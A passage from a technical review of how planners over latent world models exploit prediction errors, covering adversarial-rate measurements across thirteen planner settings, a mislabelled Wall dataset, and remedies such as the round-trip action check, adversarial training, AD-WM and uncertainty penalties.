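A longer search almost always lowers the predicted cost of the plan it returns, but it may not lower the true cost. Some plans have a low predicted cost because they lead to the goal, and others only because the model mispredicts their outcome. A planner that keeps the plans with the lowest predicted cost selects both kinds.

### How much of a predicted improvement is real

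Suppose CEM has drawn a batch of plans for one start and goal. The predicted cost of each plan is its true cost plus an error:

$$\hat C = C + E.$$

The error is negative when the model underestimates the cost, so $-E$ is the model-simulator gap that Agrawal and colleagues measured for gradient descent.

Assume that, across the batch, $C$ and $E$ are Gaussian and independent of each other. If one plan has a predicted cost one unit below another's, its true cost is lower on average by the slope of a regression of $C$ on $\hat C$:

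$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(C, \hat C)}{\mathrm{var}(\hat C)} = \frac{\mathrm{var}(C)}{\mathrm{var}(C) + \mathrm{var}(E)}.$$

The two sides are equal because $C$ and $E$ are independent, so the covariance of $C$ with $C + E$ is $\mathrm{var}(C)$. The result is the share of a predicted improvement that is real.

Early in a search, the plans end in very different places. If the standard deviation is 2 for their true costs and 1 for the errors, the share is $4/(4+1) = 0.80$. As CEM narrows its distribution, the plans become more alike. If the standard deviation of the true costs falls to 0.8 and the errors don't change, the share drops to $0.64/1.64 = 0.39$. The table also shows what happens to the elites when CEM keeps the best 10% of the batch.

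| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true costs | 2 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Share of a predicted improvement that is real | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Elites' predicted cost, relative to the batch average | −3.9 | −2.2 |
| Elites' true cost, relative to the batch average | −3.1 | −0.9 |

The late column assumes that the errors stay as varied as before. If they shrank in proportion to the true costs, the share would remain at 0.80. Wang and colleagues measured declining rank correlations on PushT, which suggests that the share does fall in practice, although cost error may also contribute to the decline. A high correlation over a whole batch does not rule out a worse plan, because CEM acts only on the low-cost part of the batch, as *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* points out.

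### What can reverse progress

Independent Gaussian errors in the learned cost reduce how much a longer search improves the plan, but they cannot make the plan worse on average, because some share of the predicted improvement is always real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same result for optimization against a learned reward. In its experiments, however, the true reward eventually fell, so the paper concludes that the errors must have had a different distribution or that another mechanism was involved.

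One such mechanism is an error that depends on the true cost. Without the assumption of independence, the slope becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(C) + \mathrm{cov}(C, E)}{\mathrm{var}(C) + \mathrm{var}(E) + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(C, E)}.$$

It is negative when $\mathrm{cov}(C, E) < -\mathrm{var}(C)$. The model must underestimate the cost of bad plans by so much that they look better than good ones. This is possible only if the errors vary more than the true costs. In the early batch above they vary less, so no correlation between $C$ and $E$ could make it negative. In the late batch, a correlation below −0.8 would be enough. At −0.9, each unit of predicted improvement would raise the true cost by 0.4 on average. A search using the same model throughout can therefore lower the true cost at first and raise it later.

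In the Wall task, suppose that a plan through the door has a predicted and a true cost of 1. Another plan sends the agent into the wall, but the model predicts that the agent passes through, so the predicted cost is 0.5 and the true cost is 9. While most of the batch has costs around 50, both plans become elites, and the difference between 1 and 0.5 hardly matters. Once only plans like these two remain, the search favors those that send the agent into the wall, because their predicted cost is lower.

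Rare but very large errors can also cause a reversal, even if they are independent of the true cost. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows this for errors whose extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian distribution, and more common than extreme values of the true goal. The highest-scoring options then score well mostly because of error, and a less strict selection would have chosen better ones.

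*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the disappointment that follows when a decision-maker picks the option with the best estimate and takes that estimate at face value. If three options are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate is on average 0.85 too high. With 300 options, the size of a CEM batch, it would be about 2.9 too high. The curse concerns the gap between expectation and outcome, so it applies even when the chosen option is the best one available.

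Goodhart's law is the broader claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it. Regressional Goodhart results from an imperfect correlation between measure and goal, as in the derivation with independent errors. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leaves the range in which the correlation held, and it is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside that range. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this risk for latent planners, whose search can lower the latent cost while moving away from the actions and rollouts in the training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "overoptimization" for cases where further optimization raises the measured reward but lowers the true one.

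### Boney and colleagues' early observation

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo et al., 2019) plots predicted and true reward as a planner optimizes its actions. The models predicted physical measurements, such as joint positions, instead of image features. On Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six numbers per action, the true reward fell during the search while the predicted reward stayed high. The effect was strong with Adam and weaker with CEM. The planner did not exploit the model on Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole and each action is one number.

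Boney and colleagues concluded that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit a model's errors. They also noted that replanning can make this worse if each search starts from the previous plan, because the iterations accumulate across searches. To counter this, they penalized unfamiliar trajectories.

Another test involved planning 300 steps for a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, which gave the optimizer 900 numbers to adjust. Although there were about half a million steps of training data, after 10,000 iterations of Adam the plan changed the valves abruptly and broke the reactor's pressure limit.

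These plots show that a reversal can happen. They cover only a few planning problems, so they cannot show how common it is.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a longer search produces a worse plan in image-based latent world models. They tested the published versions of DINO-WM on 148 problems in Wall and LeWM on 200 problems each in Cube and TwoRoom. The planner was CEM with 300 samples, 30 elites and 30 iterations. Each plan had five blocks of five actions.

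A normal test executes only the final plan. Tian and colleagues executed CEM's mean after every iteration, each time from the original starting point, and recorded its predicted cost, its true cost and whether it solved the problem. They saw that the search sometimes found a plan that solved the problem and then moved to one that didn't.

Over 30 iterations, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks. On Wall, the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30. In a 60-iteration search, 28% of the plans succeeded.

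The declines on the other tasks were much smaller, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom. The peak is the best of 30 noisy measurements, so part of such a decline can be an optimizer's curse. To avoid this, Tian and colleagues also chose the stopping point on separate problems. Early stopping then gave 56% on Wall, 68% on Cube and 77% on TwoRoom, so the decline remains large on Wall, amounts to eight problems out of 200 on Cube, and disappears on TwoRoom.

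Enlarging the search by using 900 samples per iteration instead of 300 produced no statistically significant gains. Success with 900 samples was 45% on Wall, 59% on Cube and 76% on TwoRoom.

### Thirteen planners compared

Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as the fraction of problems that its final plan fails, out of those that its plan solved at some iteration of the search. They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, including the JEPA-WM recipe by Terver and colleagues.

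| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Solutions lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
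| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations lost 14% or more of the problems they had solved, and six lost 8% or less. The group with larger losses includes both planners and all three world models. CEM with DINO-WM lost half of its solutions on Wall but none on PushT or PointMaze, so the task seems to matter at least as much as the model.

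The adversarial rate can exaggerate how much a long search hurts. A plan near the success threshold may succeed after one iteration, fail after the next and succeed again later. CEM solved 76% of the Cube problems at some iteration but never more than 68% at any single iteration, so some of its 25 losses reflect fluctuation rather than steady decline. Still, in every case where Tian and colleagues could compare the solution with the later failure (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube), the model assigned the failing plan the lower cost.

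The rate also depends only on success, so on its own it cannot show whether errors come from the model or the cost. On Wall, Cube and TwoRoom, the widening gap between predicted and true cost suggests that the model is the source. The cause is less clear for Reacher, where CEM lost 47% of its solutions.

### Why the model's own predictions reveal so little

One safeguard would be to check each plan for warning signs before executing it. Tian and colleagues tested how well several scores distinguished plans that still worked from plans that had become adversarial, using problems that CEM had already solved at an earlier iteration. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

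| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted final state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the predicted states, which the planner has already optimized to look like success. The final state predicted for an adversarial plan usually resembles a real image of the goal. All but one of these states on Wall, and 95% on Cube, were as close to the training data as a real image would be.

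The actions contain slightly more information on Wall, because the adversarial plans there use unusually large actions. Limiting every action to the range of the training data cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. On Cube, the rate stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the actions were outside that range. The adversarial plans on Cube combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. On TwoRoom, the limit reduced the adversarial rate from 7% to 1% but also lowered success from 77% to 70%, so a low adversarial rate does not guarantee a good planner.

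### A labelling error on Wall

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. DINO-WM can use recorded positions of the agent as well as images. In the released Wall recordings, these two sources disagree. For an action of size 1, the images show the agent moving by 2, but its recorded position changes by only 1. The model learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the agent's position. Its prediction error on held-out data looked normal because those data contain the same mistake.

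Actions that add up to 5 move the agent 10 units, but the model predicts that they move it only 5. Judged by predicted position, larger actions therefore look better, but they make the real agent overshoot. This error probably matters little early in the search, while most plans end far from the goal. Later, making the actions larger may be one of the few ways left to reduce the predicted cost.

When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on positions corrected with the simulator, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and success rose from 39% to 82%. Using positions read from the images worked about as well, with an adversarial rate of 3% and 85% success. The additional training does not explain the improvement, because on 50 problems, fine-tuning with the original labels gave 42% success, compared with 84% for corrected labels.

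The most dramatic result therefore comes largely from a mistake in one dataset. If JEPA-WM learned from the same recordings, its two results on Wall may have the same cause. But the mistake cannot explain LeWM's losses on Cube and Reacher, because LeWM uses no position labels.

Lowering LeWM's prediction error did not reduce the problem on TwoRoom either. Tian and colleagues recalculated the averages that some of the model's layers use to rescale their inputs. This cut its prediction error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

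They also measured directly how much of a predicted improvement is real. They executed 50 candidate plans from the same iteration of CEM on Wall and compared the differences in predicted and true cost. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost, but at iteration 20 only 44% did. These numbers are close to those in the example above, but they don't explain why the true cost was already rising, since a share of 44% should still bring progress. The average may hide problems on which the share was negative, as one would expect if the model consistently underestimates the cost of plans that overshoot. The planner also returns the mean of its distribution, which may behave differently from the candidates.

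### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues propose a fix that leaves the world model unchanged. They train a small inverse dynamics network to infer the agent's action between two consecutive latent states. The planner applies this network to the predicted states of each candidate plan and adds a penalty if the inferred actions differ from the planned ones. They call this the round-trip check, because it goes from actions to predicted states and back to actions.

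The network can recover only what the two states determine. These world models predict one state per block of five actions. Suppose an agent moves along a line by the amount of each action. The blocks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, −1, 2, 0, 1) both move it 5 units to the right, so the network can infer the sum of the actions from the two states but not the individual values. On TwoRoom, a network that inferred the sum reached an $R^2$ of 0.96 on held-out data. One that inferred the individual actions reached −0.04, which is no better than always guessing the average. A network more than 20 times as large improved the second score by at most 0.02.

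A check on individual actions therefore penalizes good plans. If $\tilde g$ is the network's guess for a block $a_t$ of $k$ actions, its squared error has two parts:

$$\lVert \tilde g - a_t \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{k}\lVert s(\tilde g) - s(a_t) \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde g^{\perp} - a_t^{\perp} \rVert^2.$$

Here $s$ is the sum of a block, and $\perp$ marks what remains after subtracting the block's average from each action. For the block (3, −1, 2, 0, 1), a sensible guess is 1 for every action. The first part is then 0, because the guess has the correct sum, but the second is 10. The check would penalize this block for being uneven, even if the model predicted its result perfectly.

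Tian and colleagues keep only the part that concerns the sum. For a plan with $B$ blocks, the penalty and the new cost are

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2, \qquad \tilde C(a) = \hat C(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat C)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a),$$

where $g$ is the network that infers the sum and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the current candidates. Dividing the two standard deviations puts the cost and the penalty on the same scale. If the predicted costs have a standard deviation of 10 and the penalties one of 2, then $\beta = 1$ gives the penalty a weight of 5. Tian and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each task on about 50 separate problems.

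The check only has to change the ranking within a batch, so it can work without reliably recognizing adversarial plans, which no score managed to do. If the model scores an adversarial plan 0.5 better than a good one and the penalty has a weight of 5, the adversarial plan ranks below the good one once its penalty, before weighting, is more than 0.1 higher. Training the network took 4.5 minutes on Wall and 15 minutes on Cube, and the check slowed planning by 0.2% and 3.1%, respectively.

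The table shows how often the final plan succeeded without replanning, in the same order as before.

| World model | Task | Planner | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 64% | 79% |
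| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 100% | 92% |

All seven planners with high adversarial rates improved with the check, five of them significantly. Among the other six, only CEM on TwoRoom improved, and not significantly. The largest drop was 15 percentage points, for JEPA-WM on PushT. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and using the check only where it is high. Across all settings, the adversarial rate and the gain from the check had a rank correlation of 0.85. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a planner that loses many solutions has more to regain.

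The check works best when the result of a block depends only on the sum of its actions. This is roughly true for an agent that moves freely on a plane. It is less true for Reacher, where the actions are torques on two joints and their order affects the movement, and the gain there was only four points.

Some model errors could pass the check on any task. For example, if the model predicts that an agent driving right will go through a wall, the predicted states still show movement to the right, and the network may infer exactly the actions in the plan. If it does, the check finds no disagreement between the actions and the predictions.

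The planner can also optimize against the check itself. With the check, 76% of plans on Wall succeeded after 30 iterations, but only 65% did in the test with 60. That is still far better than the 28% that succeeded without the check. On Cube and TwoRoom, doubling the number of iterations made little difference.

### ACID reads back single actions

The idea of reading actions back during planning comes from *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026). Their method also trains a network to infer actions from consecutive states. The penalty compares each action with the one inferred for it, and is scaled by the same ratio of standard deviations.

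Seo and colleagues report gains for all four world models they tested. With LeWM, success rose from 70% to 74% on Cube, from 76% to 88% on Reacher and from 96% to 100% on PushT. With PLDM, it rose by 10, 14 and 4 percentage points. In rope manipulation with DINO-WM, the average distance between the final and desired shapes fell from 1.38 to 0.56, but they tested only ten starting positions. The success rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 trials per condition. A four-point gain would then be two more successes.

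They say the method's main assumption is that two consecutive observations identify the action between them. A model that predicts one state for every five actions violates this assumption. Tian and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of penalty with the same network design and training data. The last three columns show results with replanning.

| Planning cost | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning | TwoRoom, replanning |
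|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost only | 39% | 64% | 77% | 88% | 70% | 85% |
| With single actions read back | 64% | 71% | 78% | 76% | 75% | 83% |
| With sums read back | 76% | 79% | 81% | 89% | 81% | 87% |

Reading back single actions helped without replanning, although less than reading back sums. With replanning on Wall, reading back single actions reduced success from 88% to 76%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Tian and colleagues tuned the weight of their own penalty for each task but took the other weight from Seo and colleagues. Sums also did better on all three tasks when both penalties had the same weight, at both weights tested. Increasing the weight from 0.5 to 1 lowered success with single actions on every task, as one would expect if part of the penalty falls on good plans.

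With replanning on Wall, the round-trip check scored 89%, barely better than plain CEM at 88%. The released test procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, just before further searching starts to make the plans worse, so anyone who follows it would not notice the decline.

### Is CEM robust to model error?

Agrawal and colleagues wrote that CEM "appears more robust to model error" than gradient descent, based on the PointMaze test with DINO-WM described earlier. Tian and colleagues' results on this task agree, since CEM solved all 50 problems and lost none. But PointMaze is one of only two combinations with an adversarial rate of zero, and CEM lost 52% of its solutions on Wall with the same kind of world model. CEM may still exploit model errors less readily than gradient descent, as it did in the tests by Boney and colleagues, without being robust in general.

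More search can also help. When Seo and colleagues raised the number of samples per iteration on Reacher from 30 to 300, success with the ordinary cost rose from 68% to 76% for LeWM and from 58% to 76% for PLDM. This is compatible with the losses that Tian and colleagues found on the same task, because Seo and colleagues' robots replanned, and more samples make each update less noisy without adding iterations.

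The evidence for those losses comes from a single recent preprint, and no independent group seems to have repeated its test. The closest attempt is *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026), which used LeWM on PushT with a different planner, a small network that turns gradients into changes to the plan. Chen tested eight scenes with each of two versions of the predictor, giving 16 cases. In each case, the agent first executed the same ten actions. The next search ran for 4, 8 or 12 updates, and all later searches ran for 8.

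The agent succeeded in 9 cases with 4 updates, 8 cases with 8 and 7 cases with 12. The additional updates turned no failures into successes. With one predictor, going from 4 to 8 updates lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. With the other, the same happened when going from 8 to 12 updates lowered the predicted cost from 21.7 to 7.5. Both new failures occurred in the same scene, so they are weak evidence of how common the effect is. Chen does not identify the cause, which could be the predictor, the latent distance or the later searches.

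## How can planners be kept from exploiting model errors?

The round-trip check and ACID leave the world model unchanged and add a penalty to the planner's cost. Designers can also retrain the model to reduce the errors a planner could exploit, or restrict which plans the search considers. Many of these remedies keep the planner close to recorded behaviour, which can also stop it from finding good plans that nobody recorded.

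### Retraining on the planner's own plans

Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the model-simulator gap (a plan's true cost minus its predicted cost) arises partly because the planner reaches situations unfamiliar to the model. To test this, they measured the one-step error, which is the difference between each predicted state and the encoding of the state that the simulator produces next. For DINO-WM on PushT, this error was larger on planned trajectories than on expert ones.

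Their first remedy, Online World Modeling, collects data from those situations:

1. Take the start and goal of a recorded trajectory and plan between them with gradient descent.
2. Execute the plan in the simulator, wherever it leads.
3. Encode the resulting images and store them with the planned actions as a corrected trajectory.
4. Train the predictor on the corrected trajectories and repeat with the updated model.

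If the model predicts that the agent will pass through a wall, the corrected trajectory shows the agent stopping at the wall, so the next search has one fewer error to exploit.

The method needs a simulator, or a robot that can safely execute bad plans. Simulators are also slower than the model. Agrawal and colleagues needed 0.03 seconds to roll out 25 steps in DINO-WM, about one second in the PushT simulator and 4.5 seconds in the Wall simulator. At that speed, executing their 1,920 Wall plans one after another takes about 2.4 hours, not counting planning.

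### Training on worst-case perturbations

Their second remedy, Adversarial World Modeling, needs only the existing recordings. During training, it alters each recorded state and action slightly, in whichever direction most increases the prediction error, and trains the predictor to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_z| \le \epsilon_z,\; |\delta_a| \le \epsilon_a} \lVert \mathrm{pred}_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2\Big].$$

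The limits $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ apply to each number separately. The inner maximization searches for the worst alteration within these limits, and the outer minimization adjusts the predictor's weights $\theta$.

A simplified case shows why this smooths the model. Suppose the predictor has a single output, its error on the unaltered input is $e$, and within the limit $\epsilon$ the output changes linearly with gradient $g$. The worst alteration moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, so the largest squared error is

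$$\big(|e| + \epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert_1\big)^2,$$

where $\lVert g \rVert_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training can reduce this only by making the prediction more accurate or the gradient smaller. With many inputs, the second term can easily dominate. If the output changes by only 0.0001 per unit of each of DINO-WM's roughly 98,000 features and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the worst alteration shifts the output by $0.05 \times 98{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.49$. Psenka and colleagues exploited the same sensitivity when they made the model predict an instant arrival at the goal.

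Finding the exact maximum would take a lot of computation, so Agrawal and colleagues approximate it with one step. They start from a random alteration within the limits, compute the gradient of the error, move every number by 1.25 times its limit in the direction that increases the error, and cut any excess back to the limit. Each training update takes two backward passes instead of one. Using three such steps raised the training time on PointMaze from 120 to 201 minutes per pass through the data, but the success rate stayed at 94%.

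The method has the side effect of teaching the predictor to ignore small differences between actions, because the target $z_{t+1}$ stays the same even though a robot that took the altered action would end up somewhere slightly different. The alterations therefore have to be small. On Wall, Agrawal and colleagues found that large alterations to the image features could reduce success considerably.

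### What the retrained models achieve

Agrawal and colleagues tested each combination on 50 start-goal pairs per task, replanning after every block of actions. The gradient planner used Adam. The table gives success rates in percent, except for Rope and Granular (pushing a rope or loose particles into shape), where it gives a similarity score from 0 to 100.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, retrained on planned trajectories | Gradient planner, adversarially trained | CEM, original model |
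|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not reported | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 17.7 | not reported | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Granular | 74.1 | not reported | 78.7 | 80.3 |

Adversarial training improved gradient-based planning on every task, and the gain on Reacher is much too large to be due to chance. The lead over CEM is less certain, at three trials out of 50 on PointMaze, five on Reacher and seven on Wall.

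The last two columns also differ in both the planner and the model. The first version of the paper includes the missing comparison of both planners on the same adversarially trained models, with slightly different numbers. CEM reached 92% on PushT, 98% on PointMaze and 94% on Wall, and the gradient planner reached 92%, 94% and 94%. So adversarial training also helped CEM, and the gradient planner caught up with CEM but did not surpass it. Its remaining advantage is that it needs only about a tenth of CEM's planning time.

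Some of the gain on Wall may have another explanation. Agrawal and colleagues trained on the released recordings, in which Tian and colleagues later found the labelling error. Adversarial training also alters the recorded positions, which may have made the model rely less on the wrong labels.

Adversarial training can also help world models other than DINO-WM. One additional pass through the data raised LeWM's success with gradient-based planning from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall, although it still did worse than adversarially trained DINO-WM on both tasks.

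### Is missing data the main cause?

Retraining the model on planned trajectories did not make plans succeed more often on PushT or Wall, and Agrawal and colleagues infer that poor data coverage is not the main cause of the model-simulator gap. Their one-step errors give this some support, since after retraining the model's error was no longer larger on planned trajectories than on expert ones for either task.

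PointMaze fits the inference less well. The plot of the gap comes from this task, and retraining did raise success here, from 68% to 88%. The one-step errors were too small to show whether coverage had improved.

The two remedies also used different amounts of data. Online World Modeling used 6,000 trajectories for PushT and 500 for PointMaze, while adversarial training used about 20,000 and 2,000. Adversarial training also widens coverage, because it adds slightly altered copies of every recorded state and action. Its success could therefore come from smoother gradients, wider coverage or both.

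In the first version of the paper, retraining on planned trajectories lowered CEM's success on PointMaze from 90% to 62% when the agent executed a single plan without replanning. According to the pseudocode, the predictor trains only on the new trajectories, so it may have become less accurate on other plans, including those that CEM considers. The experiments show that accuracy on the planner's own trajectories is not enough for reliable planning, but they don't rule out missing data as a major cause of planning failures. A better test would mix planned trajectories with the original recordings and give both methods the same amount of data.

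### Low prediction error need not produce a good ranking

*AD-WM* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem that more accurate prediction may not solve. The training data contain only the outcome of the action taken, but a planner has to compare different actions from the same state. If little changes from one image to the next, a model can achieve a low error by copying the current state and ignoring the action, but it then predicts the same cost for every plan.

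Suppose a latent state consists of two numbers, the position of a cube and the brightness of the scene, both currently 0. One action moves the cube to 0.05 and the other to −0.05, and the goal is (0.05, 0). Model A always predicts no change. Model B predicts the cube's movement correctly but always adds 0.1 to the brightness.

| | Squared prediction error | Predicted cost, right action | Predicted cost, wrong action |
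|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Model B | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |

Model B has four times the error of model A, but only model B ranks the right action first. Its error is the same for both actions, so it doesn't change their ranking. With model A, any small additional error would determine which plan the search selects.

AD-WM changes LeWM's training in two ways. First, the predictor outputs the change from the current state instead of the whole next state. Second, additional networks learn to recover the action from the current state and the predicted next state. Their error also trains the predictor, which penalizes it for ignoring the action. One network recovers the action's learned encoding, and another recovers a standardized version whose scale cannot drift during training. Unlike the round-trip check and ACID, AD-WM discards these networks before planning,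 so they don't slow the search.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Cube with difficult starting positions, in which the gripper isn't touching the cube and the cube is some distance from its goal. They also had each model rank 300 plans and executed all of them. They measured elite regret, which is the difference in true latent cost between the best of the model's 30 top-ranked plans and the best of all 300, divided by the range of true costs. If the true costs range from 1 to 11 and the best of the 30 has a cost of 1.74, the regret is 0.074.

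| Model | One-step error (× 1,000) | Rank correlation over all 300 plans | Elite regret | Success from difficult starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 2.72 | 0.460 | 0.074 | 3.7% |
| Predicting changes | 3.61 | 0.469 | 0.046 | 34.7% |
| Predicting changes, direct action recovery | 3.43 | 0.470 | 0.043 | 37.1% |
| Predicting changes, standardized action recovery | 4.20 | 0.454 | 0.029 | 54.7% |
| AD-WM (all of these) | 4.27 | 0.448 | 0.029 | 52.0% |

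The model with the lowest error had by far the lowest success rate, while the model with the highest error had one of the two highest success rates. The rank correlation over all plans was nearly the same for every model. Elite regret followed success much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across 15 training runs, which makes sense because CEM uses only the elites.

The values in the error column are hard to compare across models because each model has its own encoder, and an encoder that spreads its states farther apart produces larger errors even if the predictions are equally good. Elite regret removes this difference in scale by dividing by the range of costs, but like the earlier rank tests, it still relies on the model's own encoder.

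On other tasks, the gains were smaller. With the usual starting positions, success rose from 73.3% to 90.7% on Cube, from 76.7% to 83.3% on Reacher and from 90% to 98% on TwoRoom, but fell from 94% to 92% on PushT. The Reacher result is still below the 86% that Maes and colleagues reported for the original LeWM.

Qiu and colleagues also applied the method to V-JEPA 2-AC and compared it with the standard version on a real Franka arm. Both versions used the same frozen encoder, training data and search. The modified version succeeded in 32 of 45 basic pick-and-place trials, and the standard version in 19. When the goal image specified which object to move, the modified version moved the right one to its destination in 17 of 27 trials, and the standard version in 9. The experimenters supplied intermediate goal images in these trials. They also tested each model in a separate block of trials,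 so a change in conditions between blocks could account for part of the difference.

AD-WM makes the predictor respond more clearly to the action, whereas adversarial training makes it respond less to small changes in the action. The two methods could still be compatible, because adversarial training affects only very small differences, but neither paper tested the combination.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

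Instead of retraining the model, a designer can add a term to the cost that grows when the model is likely to be wrong:

$$\tilde C(a) = \hat C(a) + \beta\, u(a).$$

The weight $\beta$ determines how much predicted progress the planner gives up to avoid a risky plan. The difficult part is finding a measure $u$ that is high for adversarial plans and low for good ones.

A common measure of model uncertainty is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random initial weights. The models tend to agree where the data determine the answer and make different predictions elsewhere.

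Suppose five models predict costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.5 for a plan that drives into a wall, and 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for a plan that uses the door. The averages are 0.7 and 1.0, so a planner that minimizes the average drives into the wall. The standard deviations are 0.91 and 0.06. If the planner adds $\beta$ times the standard deviation to each average, with $\beta = 1$, the penalized costs are 1.61 and 1.06, and it chooses the door. With $\beta$ below about 0.36, it would still drive into the wall.

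This idea predates JEPA-type latent world models. PETS, published by Kurtland Chua and colleagues in 2018, combines an ensemble with CEM and averages the predicted reward over the models, without an explicit penalty. Two methods from 2020 use ensembles to train a policy from recorded data. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, ends the episode with a very low reward if the models' disagreement about a step exceeds a threshold.

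An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training and planning. With five predictors, a LeWM plan on PushT would need 225,000 predictor evaluations instead of 45,000. An ensemble also misses errors that all its members share. Five models trained on the mislabelled Wall recordings would probably all underestimate how far the agent moves, and their agreement would make the adversarial plans look safe.

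### Penalizing unfamiliar plans

Boney and colleagues, whose planner exploited its model on Half-cheetah, measured unfamiliarity instead of disagreement. They trained a denoising autoencoder on short segments of recorded trajectories, including both states and actions. The network learns to restore the original segment from a noisy copy.

Its corrections show where the data lie. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible denoiser $g$ satisfies

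$$g(x) - x = \sigma^2\, \nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the probability density of the noisy data. Each correction therefore points towards more common segments. If the data are a single number with a standard deviation of 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the best denoiser multiplies its input by 0.8. It corrects an ordinary value of 0.5 by 0.1 and an unusual value of 3 by 0.6. The squared correction, 0.01 or 0.36, can serve as the penalty $u$.

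Boney and colleagues report that this penalty improves planning with both gradient-based and sampling-based search. The method may not carry over from physical measurements to image features. In tests by Tian and colleagues, the final states predicted for adversarial plans looked as familiar as real ones. A denoiser given both the actions and the states has a better chance of detecting such plans, because it could detect that a familiar action rarely produces the predicted change.

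### A second check on the goal

LEAP, the planner in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, adds a different kind of term. A small network, the decoder, reads physical quantities such as positions from the predicted latent states. The penalty is the squared difference between these quantities and their values at the goal, averaged over the last two predicted states:

$$\tilde C(a) = \hat C(a) + \frac{\lambda}{2D} \sum_{t=H}^{H+1} \lVert \mathrm{dec}(\hat z_t) - y_g \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = 10.$$

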